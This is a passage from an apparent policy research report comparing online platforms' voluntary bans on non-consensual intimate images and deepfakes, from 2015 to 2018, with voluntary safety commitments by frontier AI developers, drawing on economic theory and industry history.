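# Fast voluntary takedowns by online platforms and what they show about self-regulation by frontier AI developers

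## Background: platform takedowns and AI developers' safety promises

Online platforms such as Reddit, YouTube and X host text, images and video that their users post, and each platform decides what to prohibit. A voluntary takedown is a platform's removal or banning of content that no law in force required it to remove. Since 2015, platforms have done this with sexual pictures or videos published without the consent of the person shown (often called revenge porn), terrorist material and pornographic deepfakes. A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to do or say something they did not.

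These bans are relevant to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. These companies also govern themselves partly through promises. Some binding law applies to them, such as the European Union's AI Act, but much of AI policy still centres on voluntary action, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The main AI promises date only from 2023, while platforms have a record of more than ten years. Applying lessons from platforms to AI developers is reasoning by analogy, so it matters how each kind of promise works.

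### How a platform removes content

A platform needs a written rule, a way to find posts that break it, and a person or system to decide each case. The simplest way to find posts is to wait for complaints. The California Attorney General's *Industry Appendix of Resources on Non-Consensual Distribution Of Sexually Intimate Images* collects seven companies' rules and complaint routes from around 2015, which differ a good deal. Pinterest aimed to take down reported images within 48 hours and did not check that the person complaining was the person shown. Google removed links from its search results on request but warned that the page would still exist.

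Platforms also respond to complaints in different ways. According to *SoK* (2022), a survey of research on content moderation, a platform may delete a post automatically once enough users flag it, or pass it to human moderators. Many platforms also use software to look for violations that no one has reported. In private spaces, however, user reports remain the main way to find abuse, as *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* (2025) notes.

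Relying on complaints leaves the work to the victim, who has to find the image, report it, and do the same again when another copy appears. Hashes reduce that work. A hash is a short code that software computes from a file, and platforms can use it to recognise copies without passing the file around. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit that began in 2017 with four member companies, runs a shared database of hashes of terrorist and violent extremist material. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) describes the procedure:

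1. A member company finds a terrorist video on its service and computes a hash.
2. If the video fits the forum's criteria, the hash goes into the database, without any user data.
3. A user uploads a copy to a second member's platform, which hashes the upload and checks the code against the database.
4. If the codes match, the second platform sends the upload to a human reviewer and decides under its own rules what to do.

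The database therefore does not remove content itself. At the end of 2025 it held about 2.4 million hashes representing some 408,000 distinct items, and the forum had 39 members. Companies are free to join and leave. Anthropic joined in 2025, and X, a founding member, left.

According to GIFCT, a cryptographic hash identifies only exact copies, while a perceptual hash also identifies files that look similar. StopNCII.org, a service that Meta and the British charity SWGfL built for intimate images, lets people compute a hash on their own device and sends only the hash to participating platforms. Its *FAQ* lists perceptual hashes for photographs but a cryptographic hash, MD5, for videos, so a trimmed video will not match. According to the *FAQ*, cropping or filters can also prevent a match for photographs, and the service does not work on encrypted messaging or on platforms that have not joined.

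Matching makes a ban much easier to enforce against known material. A larger limit, as *Do You See What I See?* (2022) stresses, is that it finds only what is already in the database, so it misses a newly made deepfake. A hash also cannot distinguish propaganda from a news report that shows the same clip.

### What Section 230 protected and did not protect

In the United States, a platform that left such material up usually ran little legal risk because of Section 230, a 1996 statute titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* in the U.S. Code. Under its main clause, no online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a defamatory message, the victim can sue the user but not the site. Courts have dismissed claims of negligence, housing discrimination and cyberstalking on the same ground,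 according to the Congressional Research Service's brief *Section 230* (2024).

A second clause protects a service from liability when it restricts material in good faith because it considers the material objectionable, even if the Constitution protects the speech. Platforms were thus largely safe whether they acted or not, so liability under existing law explains rather little of what they did.

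The shield does not stop federal criminal prosecutions, and it does not cover intellectual property, communications privacy or, since 2018, certain sex trafficking claims. It does block state criminal and civil law and federal civil claims, as the digital rights group EFF (2019) summarises. So a state that made revenge porn a crime could prosecute the person who posted it but generally not the site that hosted it. The exception for federal crimes made little difference for intimate images of adults, because Congress did not specifically criminalise publishing them without consent until May 2025.

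Copyright was different because a website gets immunity for its users' copyright violations only if it follows set procedures, as Freedom Forum's *What Is Section 230 and Why Should I Care?* explains. Copyright normally belongs to whoever took the picture, so a woman could demand removal under copyright law if she had photographed herself, but not if a former partner had taken the picture.

Section 230 also does not protect content that a service develops itself. In some courts, a provider loses immunity if it is responsible for what makes the content illegal. Producing an image with an AI model at a user's request seems closer to developing content than storing the user's own file on a website does, so AI developers probably cannot count on the same protection.

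### What "ahead of the law" means

Laws that punish people for posting intimate images came before laws that require platforms to remove them. According to *'Revenge Porn' Reform*, by the law professor Mary Anne Franks, only three states had criminalised the disclosure of adults' intimate images before 2013, but 38 states and Washington, D.C. had done so by July 2017. Virginia's statute dates from 2014, and its current text, *Section 18.2-386.2* of the Virginia Code, expressly exempts online services from responsibility for content that another person provided.

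Laws took longer to cover faked images. Virginia extended its law to them from 1 July 2019, according to the law firm Williams Mullen's *Virginia Takes First Step to Address “Deep Fake” Images and Video* (2019). The Daily Beast's *Virginia Is the First State to Criminalize Distribution of ‘Deepfake’ Revenge Porn* reported that it was the first state to do so. In 2022, Congress let victims sue the person who disclosed an image. The Take It Down Act of 2025 then made publishing such images a federal crime and gave platforms a year to set up a removal process, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, announced in *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) that it began enforcing the removal duty on 19 May 2026.

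The table sets the main voluntary steps beside these laws. It covers the United States, and Britain where a British rule came later.

| Date | What the platforms did | Law on the person who posted | Law obliging the host to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March 2015 | Reddit's ban on intimate images shared without consent took effect | Crime in some US states; no specific federal crime | No federal duty until May 2026 |
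| 22 July 2015 | Microsoft opened a reporting page for removals from Bing, OneDrive and Xbox Live | As above | As above |
| 2017 | Four companies started GIFCT to act jointly against terrorist material | Federal criminal law applied, to hosts as well | No general US removal duty; first British codes of practice in March 2025 |
| Week to 7 February 2018 | Discord, Gfycat, Pornhub, Twitter and then Reddit banned pornographic deepfakes | 38 states and Washington, D.C. punished disclosure of real images; the first state law naming fakes came in July 2019 | No federal duty until May 2026 |

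Vice's *Reddit Shuts Down Deepfakes* gives the 2018 sequence of events, and Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Bans AI-Created ‘Deepfakes’ Pornography Videos* (2018) gives the date of Reddit's ban. The UK government's *Explanatory memorandum* on its online safety codes gives the British date for terrorist content. Ofcom, Britain's regulator, went further on intimate images in May 2026, when its *Statement* (2026) recommended hash matching for certain services. It expected this to take effect in autumn 2026.

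Reddit's first ban thus came just over eleven years before the federal removal duty took effect, and the deepfake bans came just over eight years before it. But a federal law was already a prospect when the platforms acted. When Reddit announced its 2015 rule, a member of Congress was working on a federal bill, and CNN suggested that the threat of one could push more sites to act.

### What AI developers promise

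A voluntary commitment is a public promise, often made at a government's request, with no legal penalty for breaking it. The best known are the eight that the White House obtained from 15 AI companies in 2023, with Apple signing in 2024. Wang and colleagues group them by purpose. For product safety, companies promised to test models by attacking them (red-teaming) and to share information about dangers. For security, they promised to guard model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to pay outsiders who report flaws. For public trust, they promised to mark AI-made content, report what models can and cannot do, research risks to society, and use AI on large social problems.

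The wording left much open to interpretation. The July 2023 version applied to models more powerful overall than any then released, while the September version applied to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. No one was responsible for checking compliance. The text also seldom specified what compliance required, so Wang and colleagues had to break the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators to score companies. Later promises include the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

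A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), sets capability thresholds, such as giving substantial help towards chemical or biological weapons, or speeding up AI research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In the 2024 and 2025 versions, a model that reached certain thresholds triggered stricter security and release standards. The February 2026 version added published safety goals and reports estimating the risk from all the company's deployed models. Anthropic posts the dated versions, so outsiders can at least see what changed.

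A promise not to train or release a model restricts the developer itself and may delay its main product, whereas Reddit's ban restricted other people and affected a small part of the site's content. Outsiders can also check whether a platform enforces its rule by searching the site or filing a complaint. AI developers train their models in private, and the public mostly learns what they choose to disclose.

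A ban on revenge porn applies to images that already exist, whereas a safety framework applies if a model reaches a certain level of ability. The company that wants to release the model usually judges whether it has. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Moderators rarely have such difficulty telling whether a photograph shows a naked person, though they may struggle to establish consent.

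AI developers have some rules that resemble those of online platforms. They forbid certain uses of their models, and some run software that screens users' requests and the model's outputs. Evidence from platforms applies more easily to these rules than to promises about training.

### What to ask of each case

For both platforms and AI developers, we can ask how quickly a company adopted a rule, how much the rule covered, and whether the company still enforced it later.

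How quickly a platform acted depends on when you start counting. The deepfake bans of 2018 came within about a week of one another. Reddit's 2015 rule looks slower because it followed a hack of celebrity photographs the year before, when the company was criticized for removing the stolen pictures slowly. Coverage includes who has to act as well as what the rule forbids. Under the 2015 rule, the person in the picture had to email Reddit to have it removed, and the same picture could turn up elsewhere on the site. For an AI developer, coverage means which models and which dangers a promise includes. Durability means whether a rule stays in place and whether the company still enforces it after the pressure has eased. A policy page can show only whether the rule is still in place, because a company can keep a rule without enforcing it.

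As for what moves companies, the pressures to compare are these:

- Reputation, among users, the press and the public.
- Advertisers and paying customers, who can take their money elsewhere.
- Payment firms. A card network such as Visa or Mastercard sets the rules on which merchants can take card payments, and a payment processor handles the payments under those rules. Either can cut off a site's income.
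- App stores, chiefly Apple's and Google's, which can refuse to carry an app.
- Law and regulatory threat, the latter being the prospect, as the company sees it, that a law or penalty will follow if it does not act.
- Staff, who can object, leak or leave.

Several of these motives usually act at once, so it is hard to credit any one of them. CNN suggested in 2015 that Reddit's ban might have come from a change of culture, fear of future criminal liability or a wish to grow, but did not choose between them. Reddit's head of community, Jessica Moreno, said the team had acted because users cared about privacy. She may well have been right, but a company has an obvious interest in giving that answer, and its own account is not enough to tell the motives apart.

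## Theory: why companies restrict themselves before a law does

Economists and management scholars studied voluntary restraint long before social media existed, mostly in polluting industries. Their work suggests three reasons why a company might restrict itself before a law does. It may want to head off the law (pre-emption), it may share a reputation with its competitors, or it may depend on a supplier that can cut it off. Each reason has different implications for how quickly the company acts, how much its rule covers and how long the rule lasts. The rule's history can therefore give some evidence of the company's motive, even when the company's own explanation doesn't.

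### The decision as an inequality

In all three cases, a company adopts a rule when the rule costs less than the expected loss it avoids:

C < (p₀ − p₁) × L

C is the cost of the rule and L is the loss the company fears. The probability of that loss is p₀ without the rule and p₁ with it.

Suppose a company decides each year whether to follow a voluntary rule. The rule costs $10 million, and the law the company fears would cost $100 million. If the rule cuts the probability of the law from 20% to 5%, it saves $15 million on average, so the company adopts it. Later the threat fades, and the rule only cuts the probability from 8% to 3%. It now saves $5 million on average, so the company drops it.

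Whether a company adopts the rule depends on how much the rule reduces the probability of a law, not on how likely the law is to begin with. Suppose lawmakers are almost certain to act, and the rule would only cut the probability from 95% to 92%. The expected saving is 3 million, which is less than the rule costs, so the company does not adopt it.

The model is crude. Companies rarely know these probabilities, and some managers refuse to sell something because they think it is wrong. The model also treats all costs as recurring, but some rules may last because the company has already paid to set them up. If 6 of the 10 million went on building a review system, keeping the rule costs only 4 million a year, and the company would keep it even under the faded threat.

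### Pre-emption

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) compares pre-empting regulation to the way an established company keeps competitors out of its market. In the model, consumers can "enter" politics to press for regulation, but this takes resources. If companies voluntarily clean up somewhat, consumers have less to gain from a campaign and may decide that it is not worth it. The companies deter consumers by making them better off, whereas a company normally deters competitors by making entry less rewarding.

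The company only has to do enough to prevent the campaign, which favours modest rules. In the invented example, suppose a narrower rule costs 4 million and cuts the probability of the law from 20% to 8%. That saves an expected 12 million, for a net gain of 8 million. The full rule gains only 5 million, so the company picks the narrower one.

Pre-emption therefore predicts that companies will act when a law becomes a serious prospect, which may be long after the harm began, and that their rules will be narrow and aimed at whatever angers lawmakers most. It also predicts that when the threat fades, enforcement will weaken before the written rule disappears, because enforcement costs money every year and repealing a rule attracts attention. Where officials openly threaten a law, "voluntary" may be the wrong word for the companies' rules, as the law professor Danielle Citron has argued about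 terrorist material.

Maxwell and colleagues also tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation. Companies cut their releases more where membership grew. This supports the theory, but a rise in membership could plausibly strengthen the fear of boycotts as much as the fear of a law. Innes and Sam (2008) list avoiding boycotts among several other motives for cutting pollution voluntarily, along with avoiding future liability, getting fewer inspections, and bringing about stricter standards that hurt competitors more.

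Voluntary schemes can also be a sign that the threat of law is weak. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, looked at schemes in which a government offers publicity and modest technical help to companies that meet environmental goals. Earlier papers had treated these schemes as a cheap way to pre-empt clumsy regulation. In Lyon's model, governments may instead turn to them when political opposition has made a tax impossible. The White House's 2023 AI commitments could fit either account.

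### Shared reputation

A scandal at one company can hurt its competitors. Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. Every company therefore wants the industry to behave better, but would prefer that others make the effort.

Suppose a scandal would cost an industry of ten equal companies 100 million dollars in total, and one company could make it ten percentage points less likely by adopting a rule that costs 3 million. The rule would cut the industry's expected losses by 10 million but that company's by only 1 million, so the company would free-ride, leaving the others to act. A company with half the industry's business would save 5 million, so it would adopt the rule even if no one else did.

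The best evidence comes from the US chemical industry. In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish one company from another. In October 1989 the industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that all members had to adopt. According to Jennifer Nash, who studied such trade association codes, associations have imposed them only in industries that the public and government distrust or think unsafe.

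Responsible Care had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but it set no limits on pollution. Companies chose their own targets and assessed their own progress. One board member of the association described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did in the programme's first decade.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether such a programme could work. Some scholars thought it could, because companies would shame laggards at meetings, adopt new values and learn from one another. Others expected poor performers to join to hide their record (adverse selection) and members to sign up without doing the work (moral hazard).

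King and Lenox used official data on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from its size and line of business. They found that:

- Large and well-known companies were more likely to join, which fits the example of the company with half the industry's business.
- Companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business were also more likely to join.
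- Members improved no faster than non-members. Some of the models had them improving more slowly, but this result lost its statistical significance once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies.

The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so the association could truthfully have claimed a large improvement. Only the comparison with non-members suggests that membership did not cause it. That comparison has weaknesses, since members may have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier relative to non-members. The models also explained little of the variation between companies.

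King and Lenox suggest that the programme was weak partly because the chemical companies were protecting their reputation. A trade association can improve a reputation by changing what people think without fixing the problem, whereas fishermen who keep overfishing lose their own catch.

If shared reputation is the motive, we should expect a slow start, because competitors have to agree. Responsible Care began almost five years after Bhopal. We should also expect broad but vague rules that weak members can sign. The rules may last a long time on paper, because every member benefits from belonging, but enforcement will be poor unless someone outside the industry checks compliance.

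By 2002 the chemical industry had replaced its codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, an industry spokesman said in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later concluded in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance.

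### Dependence on a supplier

Payment firms and app stores can impose rules on a company that cannot easily replace them. Scholars have written less about this explanation than about the other two. *Can Self-Regulation Save Digital Platforms?* (Cusumano, Gawer and Yoffie, 2021) gives the example of Pornhub, which deleted most of its videos in December 2020 after Visa and Mastercard announced they would stop processing its payments.

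A company that misses a supplier's deadline will almost certainly lose money soon afterward. Suppose a website earns $50 million a year through card payments, and its payment processor threatens to cut it off unless it adopts a rule that would cost it $10 million. The site will probably give in within days. But if it could switch to another processor and lose only $5 million, it can refuse.

The supplier decides what the rule covers. It may demand more than the harm requires, because it loses little if the company also removes lawful material. The rule will probably last as long as the supplier insists on it and the company cannot find another supplier, even if public anger fades or bills in Congress fail.

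This still does not explain why the supplier acted. A card network may itself be trying to pre-empt a law or protect its reputation from a scandal. A scandal can also create all three pressures in the same week, so the speed of a ban is weak evidence about its cause. Later events are better evidence. Pre-emption is the likelier motive if the company stops enforcing its rule after a bill fails, while dependence is likelier if it stops after finding a new payment processor.

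### Films, video games, advertising and airline booking

The management scholars Cusumano, Gawer and Yoffie rely mainly on historical evidence, comparing digital platforms with older industries that tried to regulate themselves, mostly under threat of government action.

The threat of law helped persuade American film studios to adopt a code of conduct, but the code was only loosely enforced until ticket sales were threatened too. Cities and states had censored films since 1907, and the Supreme Court upheld this censorship in 1915. The studios formed a trade association in 1922, but producers largely ignored its guidelines. In 1930, with more than a hundred bills for stricter regulation before state legislatures, the association adopted a stricter code. It introduced fines of 25,000 dollars after a Catholic organisation threatened boycotts, and by 1945 it oversaw 95% of American films.

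The end of the code fits pre-emption well. The Supreme Court struck down New York's censorship law in 1965, and the association abandoned the code three years later. It replaced the code with age ratings, which still exist. But Lampe and McRae, whom Cusumano and colleagues cite, found that the association rated violent films with high teenage appeal more leniently than government regulators in other countries did.

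Video game companies moved faster. At a hearing in December 1993, a senator warned that Congress would police the companies if they could not police themselves, and Senator Joseph Lieberman introduced a bill for a government ratings commission. The companies proposed their own ratings board by July 1994. The board can fine companies up to $1 million for submitting misleading material, and it audits shops to see whether they check customers' ages. In 2009 the Federal Trade Commission said the video game industry had the strongest code of the three entertainment industries it had examined. Ratings cost the companies little, since they could still sell violent games with a label.

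Self-regulation worked less well in advertising. Broadcasters adopted a code of ethics in 1928 but had no means of enforcing it, and the code was largely forgotten. Tobacco companies had much more to lose. In the 1960s their trade body advised them not to sponsor programmes aimed at the young, but the average teenager still saw more than 100 cigarette advertisements a month. When a ban looked close, the industry offered to stop broadcast advertising in return for immunity from antitrust law. Congress banned the advertisements anyway, and they came off television in 1971. In terms of the inequality, the industry made its offer too late for a voluntary rule to do much to change the probability of a law.

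The airline case is only partly an example of self-regulation. American, United and other airlines ran the computer systems that travel agents used to book flights, and the systems listed their owners' flights first. Congress ordered an investigation in 1982, and the Civil Aeronautics Board, a federal regulator, then made rules against the bias. United spun off its system in 1992, and American had fully spun off its own by 2000. By then analysts thought American's system could be worth more as an independent business, so fear of regulation was not the only motive.

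Cusumano and colleagues conclude that self-regulation works best alongside a credible threat of government regulation. Without a threat, most companies see little reason to act. If the cost is very high, they fight the law through lobbying or in court. Companies are likely to regulate themselves when the threat is credible and the cost is manageable. Cusumano and colleagues place the curbs on tobacco advertising in this last group, which seems generous given how long the industry resisted them.

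Cusumano and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is small and not random. A bigger problem is that all the older industries in it faced a threat of further government intervention, so the comparison cannot show how much difference a threat makes. They also picked industries with few, fairly similar companies, where earlier researchers already expected self-regulation to succeed. And it is easier to call a threat credible once we know that the companies gave in.

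One of their internet cases suggests that companies sometimes restrict themselves without a strong threat of new law. The auction site eBay earned money on every sale, including fraudulent ones. In 1999 it introduced tougher penalties, user verification and easy access to insurance, although federal lawmakers generally opposed regulating such a young industry. eBay did face some government pressure, because authorities were already investigating auction fraud. It also dominated online auctions, so it would have suffered most of the damage if buyers had stopped trusting them, and it could act without waiting for competitors to agree.

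### Aviation and nuclear power

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power, two industries whose joint safety schemes have a better reputation. They base these lessons on regulatory documents, expert assessments, incident statistics and case histories. They argue that voluntary schemes can play an important part in governing frontier AI because these schemes use the companies' own expertise. They make recommendations to national regulators and to industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers.

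Both industries' schemes relied on help from the state. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, a pilot explains why it felt safe to report a radio misunderstanding to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. The report went to NASA, which cannot punish pilots and which protected the pilot's identity. Prompt reporting also brought limited immunity for an accidental violation. These conditions encourage honesty by making it less risky, which lowers C in the inequality, and only the regulator could grant the immunity. Airlines also share safety work through the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which Gizmodo's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* recommends as a model for AI companies.

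The US nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. King and Lenox, drawing on the work of Joseph Rees, give several reasons why INPO did better than Responsible Care. It covered fewer companies, and government regulation limited competition between them. It also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. INPO twice gave the Commission its assessment of a member, and in one case the Commission ordered a shutdown. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that INPO has close links to the industry's mutual insurer.

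The same paper compares frontier AI with nuclear power because, in both, one company's disaster could damage the whole industry's reputation. There are also few frontier developers, which should make agreement easier. But they compete much harder than nuclear operators did, and the research institute RAND cites competitive pressure as a reason to doubt that self-regulation will be enough for AI security.

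Simpson and colleagues chose aviation and nuclear power because industry bodies had been key to improving safety there. We cannot learn from a sample of successes how often such schemes succeed, or whether failed schemes had the same features. Responsible Care helps a little, because the chemical industry also had a terrible accident, an angry public and a strong trade association, so those things are not enough to make a scheme work. But INPO differed from Responsible Care in its size, the competition between its members, its inspections and the regulator behind it, and comparing the two cannot show which of these differences mattered most.

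## Case histories: bans on intimate images and deepfakes

Between February and July 2015, six large online services announced or restated rules against posting intimate images without consent. In February 2018, five services banned pornographic deepfakes within about a week. Most of these steps have exact dates, so we can check which pressures came before each one.

### The campaign before the bans

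In 2012, intimate pictures of Holly Jacobs of Miami spread across websites and reached her employer and friends. Lawyers and police told her this was not a crime, and the websites refused to take the pictures down. She found an article by Mary Anne Franks, then a law professor in Miami, and asked her to help change the law. Franks introduced her to another law professor, Danielle Citron, and Jacobs founded the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, as the two professors recall in UVA Law's *History of CCRI*.

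The law had large gaps at the time. *Criminalizing Revenge Porn* (Citron and Franks, 2014) describes a woman it calls Jane, whose former boyfriend posted her naked photograph with her contact details. Strangers wrote and called, many of them wanting sex. Police officers told her they could do nothing, because her state's harassment law required a course of conduct and he had posted only once.

The campaigners lobbied legislators and companies at the same time. In 2013, Franks drafted a model statute that became the template for a federal bill, according to *'Revenge Porn' Reform*. The companies were not receptive at first. Franks recalls that they said they were too busy removing images of child abuse. She told the Anchorage Daily News, in *For years, Harris fought online abuse against women* (2024), that some of them worried about suppressing free expression.

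By 2015 Citron had advised Facebook, Twitter and Reddit on their rules about nudity, according to Stanford CIS's *Social media sites may be better than the law*. Motherboard, Vice's technology site, later reported that the Initiative had worked with Google in 2014 on a way for victims to report images. The Initiative has also received money from Facebook and Twitter, according to HuffPost. So Citron and Franks know a lot about why the companies changed their rules, but they are not neutral sources.

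### The stolen celebrity photographs

In late August 2014, nude photographs that hackers had stolen from Jennifer Lawrence and other celebrities appeared on the message board 4chan. Reddit users gathered links to them in a forum that received more than 250 million views, according to a Forbes figure cited in Vorys' *Reddit ‘Rarely’ Removes Defamation, Other Harmful or Offensive Content*.

Reddit closed the forum six days after the leak, but not on privacy grounds (The Register, 2014). Its chief executive, Yishan Wong, said that users had kept reposting pictures after valid copyright complaints and that spammers had added links to their own sites, some of which spread malware. Reddit told Time that it had not given in to outside pressure, and said it had no plans to change its policy. On 18 September, *'The Fappening Reborn'* (Vincent, 2014) reported that several copies of the forum were still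 active on the site.

Reddit refused to adopt a rule when press coverage was most hostile, then adopted one almost six months later, after attention had moved on and the company had changed. Ellen Pao had replaced Wong in November. Reddit had also raised $50 million from investors and committed itself to building a lasting business on its traffic, according to the New York Times article *In Privacy Update, Reddit Tightens Restrictions on Nude Photos* (2015). L in the inequality had probably risen, because a company that wants investors and a wider public has more to lose from another scandal.

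### Reddit and Twitter act

Kamala Harris, then California's attorney general, had also taken up the issue, and her office was prosecuting Kevin Bollaert, who ran a website where people posted nude pictures of others with their names and locations. Through a second website, he charged victims $250 to $350 to remove the pictures. On 3 February 2015 a jury convicted him of 27 counts of extortion and identity theft, and he later received an 18-year sentence, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Kamala D. Harris Announces Three-Year Sentence* (2015).

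The next day, Harris met technology companies, victims' advocates, legislators and police in San Francisco. She had invited the companies on 9 January. *How Kamala Harris Forged Close Ties With Big Tech* (Wakabayashi, Saul and Vogel, 2020) reports that she pressed the companies without threatening legal action. Citron, who helped launch the task force, said Harris preferred incentives to penalties. Bollaert's case was a poor precedent for suing Reddit or Twitter, because he had extorted money from victims and the prosecution treated him as a publisher rather than a neutral platform. The timing of the meeting may still have made some executives nervous.

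On 23 February, Google's blogging service, Blogger, announced that it would make sexually explicit blogs private. Reddit announced its own rule a day later, as TheWrap's *Reddit Bans ‘Involuntary Pornography’ on Heels of Google’s Blogger Crackdown* (2015) noted.

Reddit gave several reasons for the change. In a statement quoted by Motherboard, the company said it had "missed a chance to be a leader" on privacy the year before and that staff had decided at a company-wide meeting to address this. Co-founder Alexis Ohanian told the New York Times that smartphones and online storage had changed the problem since Reddit began. The announcement, signed by Pao and other executives, also presented the change as a way to help the site grow, according to Federal News Network's *Reddit, Google crack down on posting nude pics*. In 2011, by contrast, Ohanian had called Reddit "a repository of links" and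 said it could not effectively police legal content.

On 2 March, Harris sponsored two state bills. One dealt with seizing images and originally included a new crime of posting a victim's personal details with an intimate picture. The other allowed search warrants in such cases and let prosecutors bring those cases where the victim lived. Neither bill would have required a platform to remove anything.

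On 11 March, the day after Reddit's rule took effect, Twitter added a line to its rules prohibiting intimate photos or videos "taken or distributed without the subject's consent" (Rayman, 2015, *Twitter bans ‘revenge porn’*). It made no formal announcement, so there was no official reason to compare with Reddit's. But Twitter had also had bad press recently, after a memo leaked in February in which its chief executive, Dick Costolo, admitted that the company "sucked" at dealing with abuse.

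Wakabayashi and colleagues correctly date both bans after Harris's meeting. Twitter belonged to her working group, but Reddit does not appear on the member list that the California Department of Justice published that autumn. Reddit could have attended the February meeting without joining the group. Still, Reddit, the first company to act, seems to have been among those least involved with Harris's office.

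### Facebook, Instagram, Google and Microsoft follow

Facebook changed very little in 2015, although lists of that year's bans usually include it. In March it reorganised its published standards, and its head of policy, Monika Bickert, said the company was only trying to explain existing practice more clearly. *The Top Social Media Platforms' Efforts To Control Cyber-Harassment* (Rubin, Sawyer and Taye, 2015) called this "largely a cosmetic change".

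Instagram, which Facebook owned, went a little further in April. It replaced guidelines that had told users not to be rude with ones that explicitly prohibited revenge porn, including threats to post it. Its public policy director attributed the change to continual complaints and confusion among users rather than to any single incident. C.A. Goldberg, a victims' law firm, credited Jacobs and Franks and predicted that other companies would follow to keep their competitive edge and gain political favour.

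Google followed on 19 June, announcing that it would remove revenge porn from search results when the person shown asked. In *"Revenge porn" and Search*, Singhal (2015) wrote that search results should reflect the whole web, but that these images served only to degrade their victims. He called the policy "narrow and limited" and compared it to removing bank account numbers. C.A. Goldberg's *OMG Google Bans Revenge Porn* (2015) likewise described it as not a great expansion of what Google already did, though important to victims.

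A federal bill had been expected since at least February. Just after Google's announcement, the office of Jackie Speier, a member of Congress from California, said she would introduce one the following month. Bracy, in *Revenge Porn*, reports that Speier, Franks and others had spent a year on the bill and consulted technology companies that could be liable under it. Google very likely knew it was coming. Twenty-one states had also passed criminal laws by then. Rugg (2015), in *Google Joins Twitter and Facebook in Banning Revenge Porn*, described the companies as fighting to get ahead of federal regulation, although he offered no evidence from inside the companies.

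Citron gives Harris's task force some of the credit and told HuffPost that Google acted within a month of its launch. But the task force dates from the February meeting, more than four months before Google announced its search policy. Google had also worked with the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative the year before, which suggests that neither Harris nor Reddit started the process.

Microsoft came last, on 22 July. Its chief online safety officer, Beauchere, wrote in *'Revenge porn'* that the company wanted to put victims back in control of their images. People could already report such images, but a new web page made reporting easier. Microsoft approved 63% of requests in the first six months, according to Windows Central's *Here's how Microsoft's crackdown on 'revenge porn' is going so far*.

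### What the rule cost Reddit

Moreno, Reddit's head of community, reported in an article for CNNMoney that Reddit received 15 removal requests from victims between 24 February and 30 March, and two more in April.

The site had nearly 160 million regular users but received only about three requests a week in the first five weeks. One employee could have handled them alongside other work.

The ban cost Reddit so little that even a weak motive would have been enough for the company to adopt it. Suppose handling requests cost Reddit $50,000 a year and another scandal like the one in 2014 would have cost it $10 million. The ban would then have paid for itself if it cut the chance of such a scandal by half a percentage point a year. We can therefore learn little from Reddit's ban about how much pressure a company needs before it accepts an expensive rule.

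The request figures don't reflect Reddit's risk of angering users who valued its permissiveness and losing the traffic that such pictures brought. Reddit limited that risk by leaving many forums alone. Motherboard found that a successor to the celebrity photograph forum was still active on the day Reddit announced its rule.

Moreno hoped the rule would discourage people from posting in the first place, and the drop from 15 requests to two is consistent with that. But the early requests may have included a backlog of old cases, or publicity may have soon faded. The low numbers could also mean that few victims knew their pictures were on Reddit.

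A rule that takes a platform little effort is also easy to keep. Pao left Reddit in July 2015, and her successor, Steve Huffman, rewrote the site's content policy within weeks. The new version still prohibited involuntary pornography, as *Reddit updates content policy, banning a 'handful' of groups* (2015) reported.

### The deepfake bans of 2018

In December 2017, Motherboard reported on a Reddit user called "deepfakes" who was using a machine learning algorithm to put celebrities' faces onto pornographic performers. His admirers soon started a forum of the same name. DW's *Reddit bans "deepfake" porn* (2018) reports that in early January another user released FakeApp, a program that made such videos much easier to produce. By 7 February the forum had about 90,000 subscribers.

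The chat service Discord, the image host Gfycat, Pornhub and Twitter all banned the videos in the week before that date. Motherboard's *Reddit Just Shut Down the Deepfakes Subreddit* (2018) reported that all four denounced involuntary pornography. Gfycat's decision affected Reddit directly, because the forum mostly linked to clips on outside hosts.

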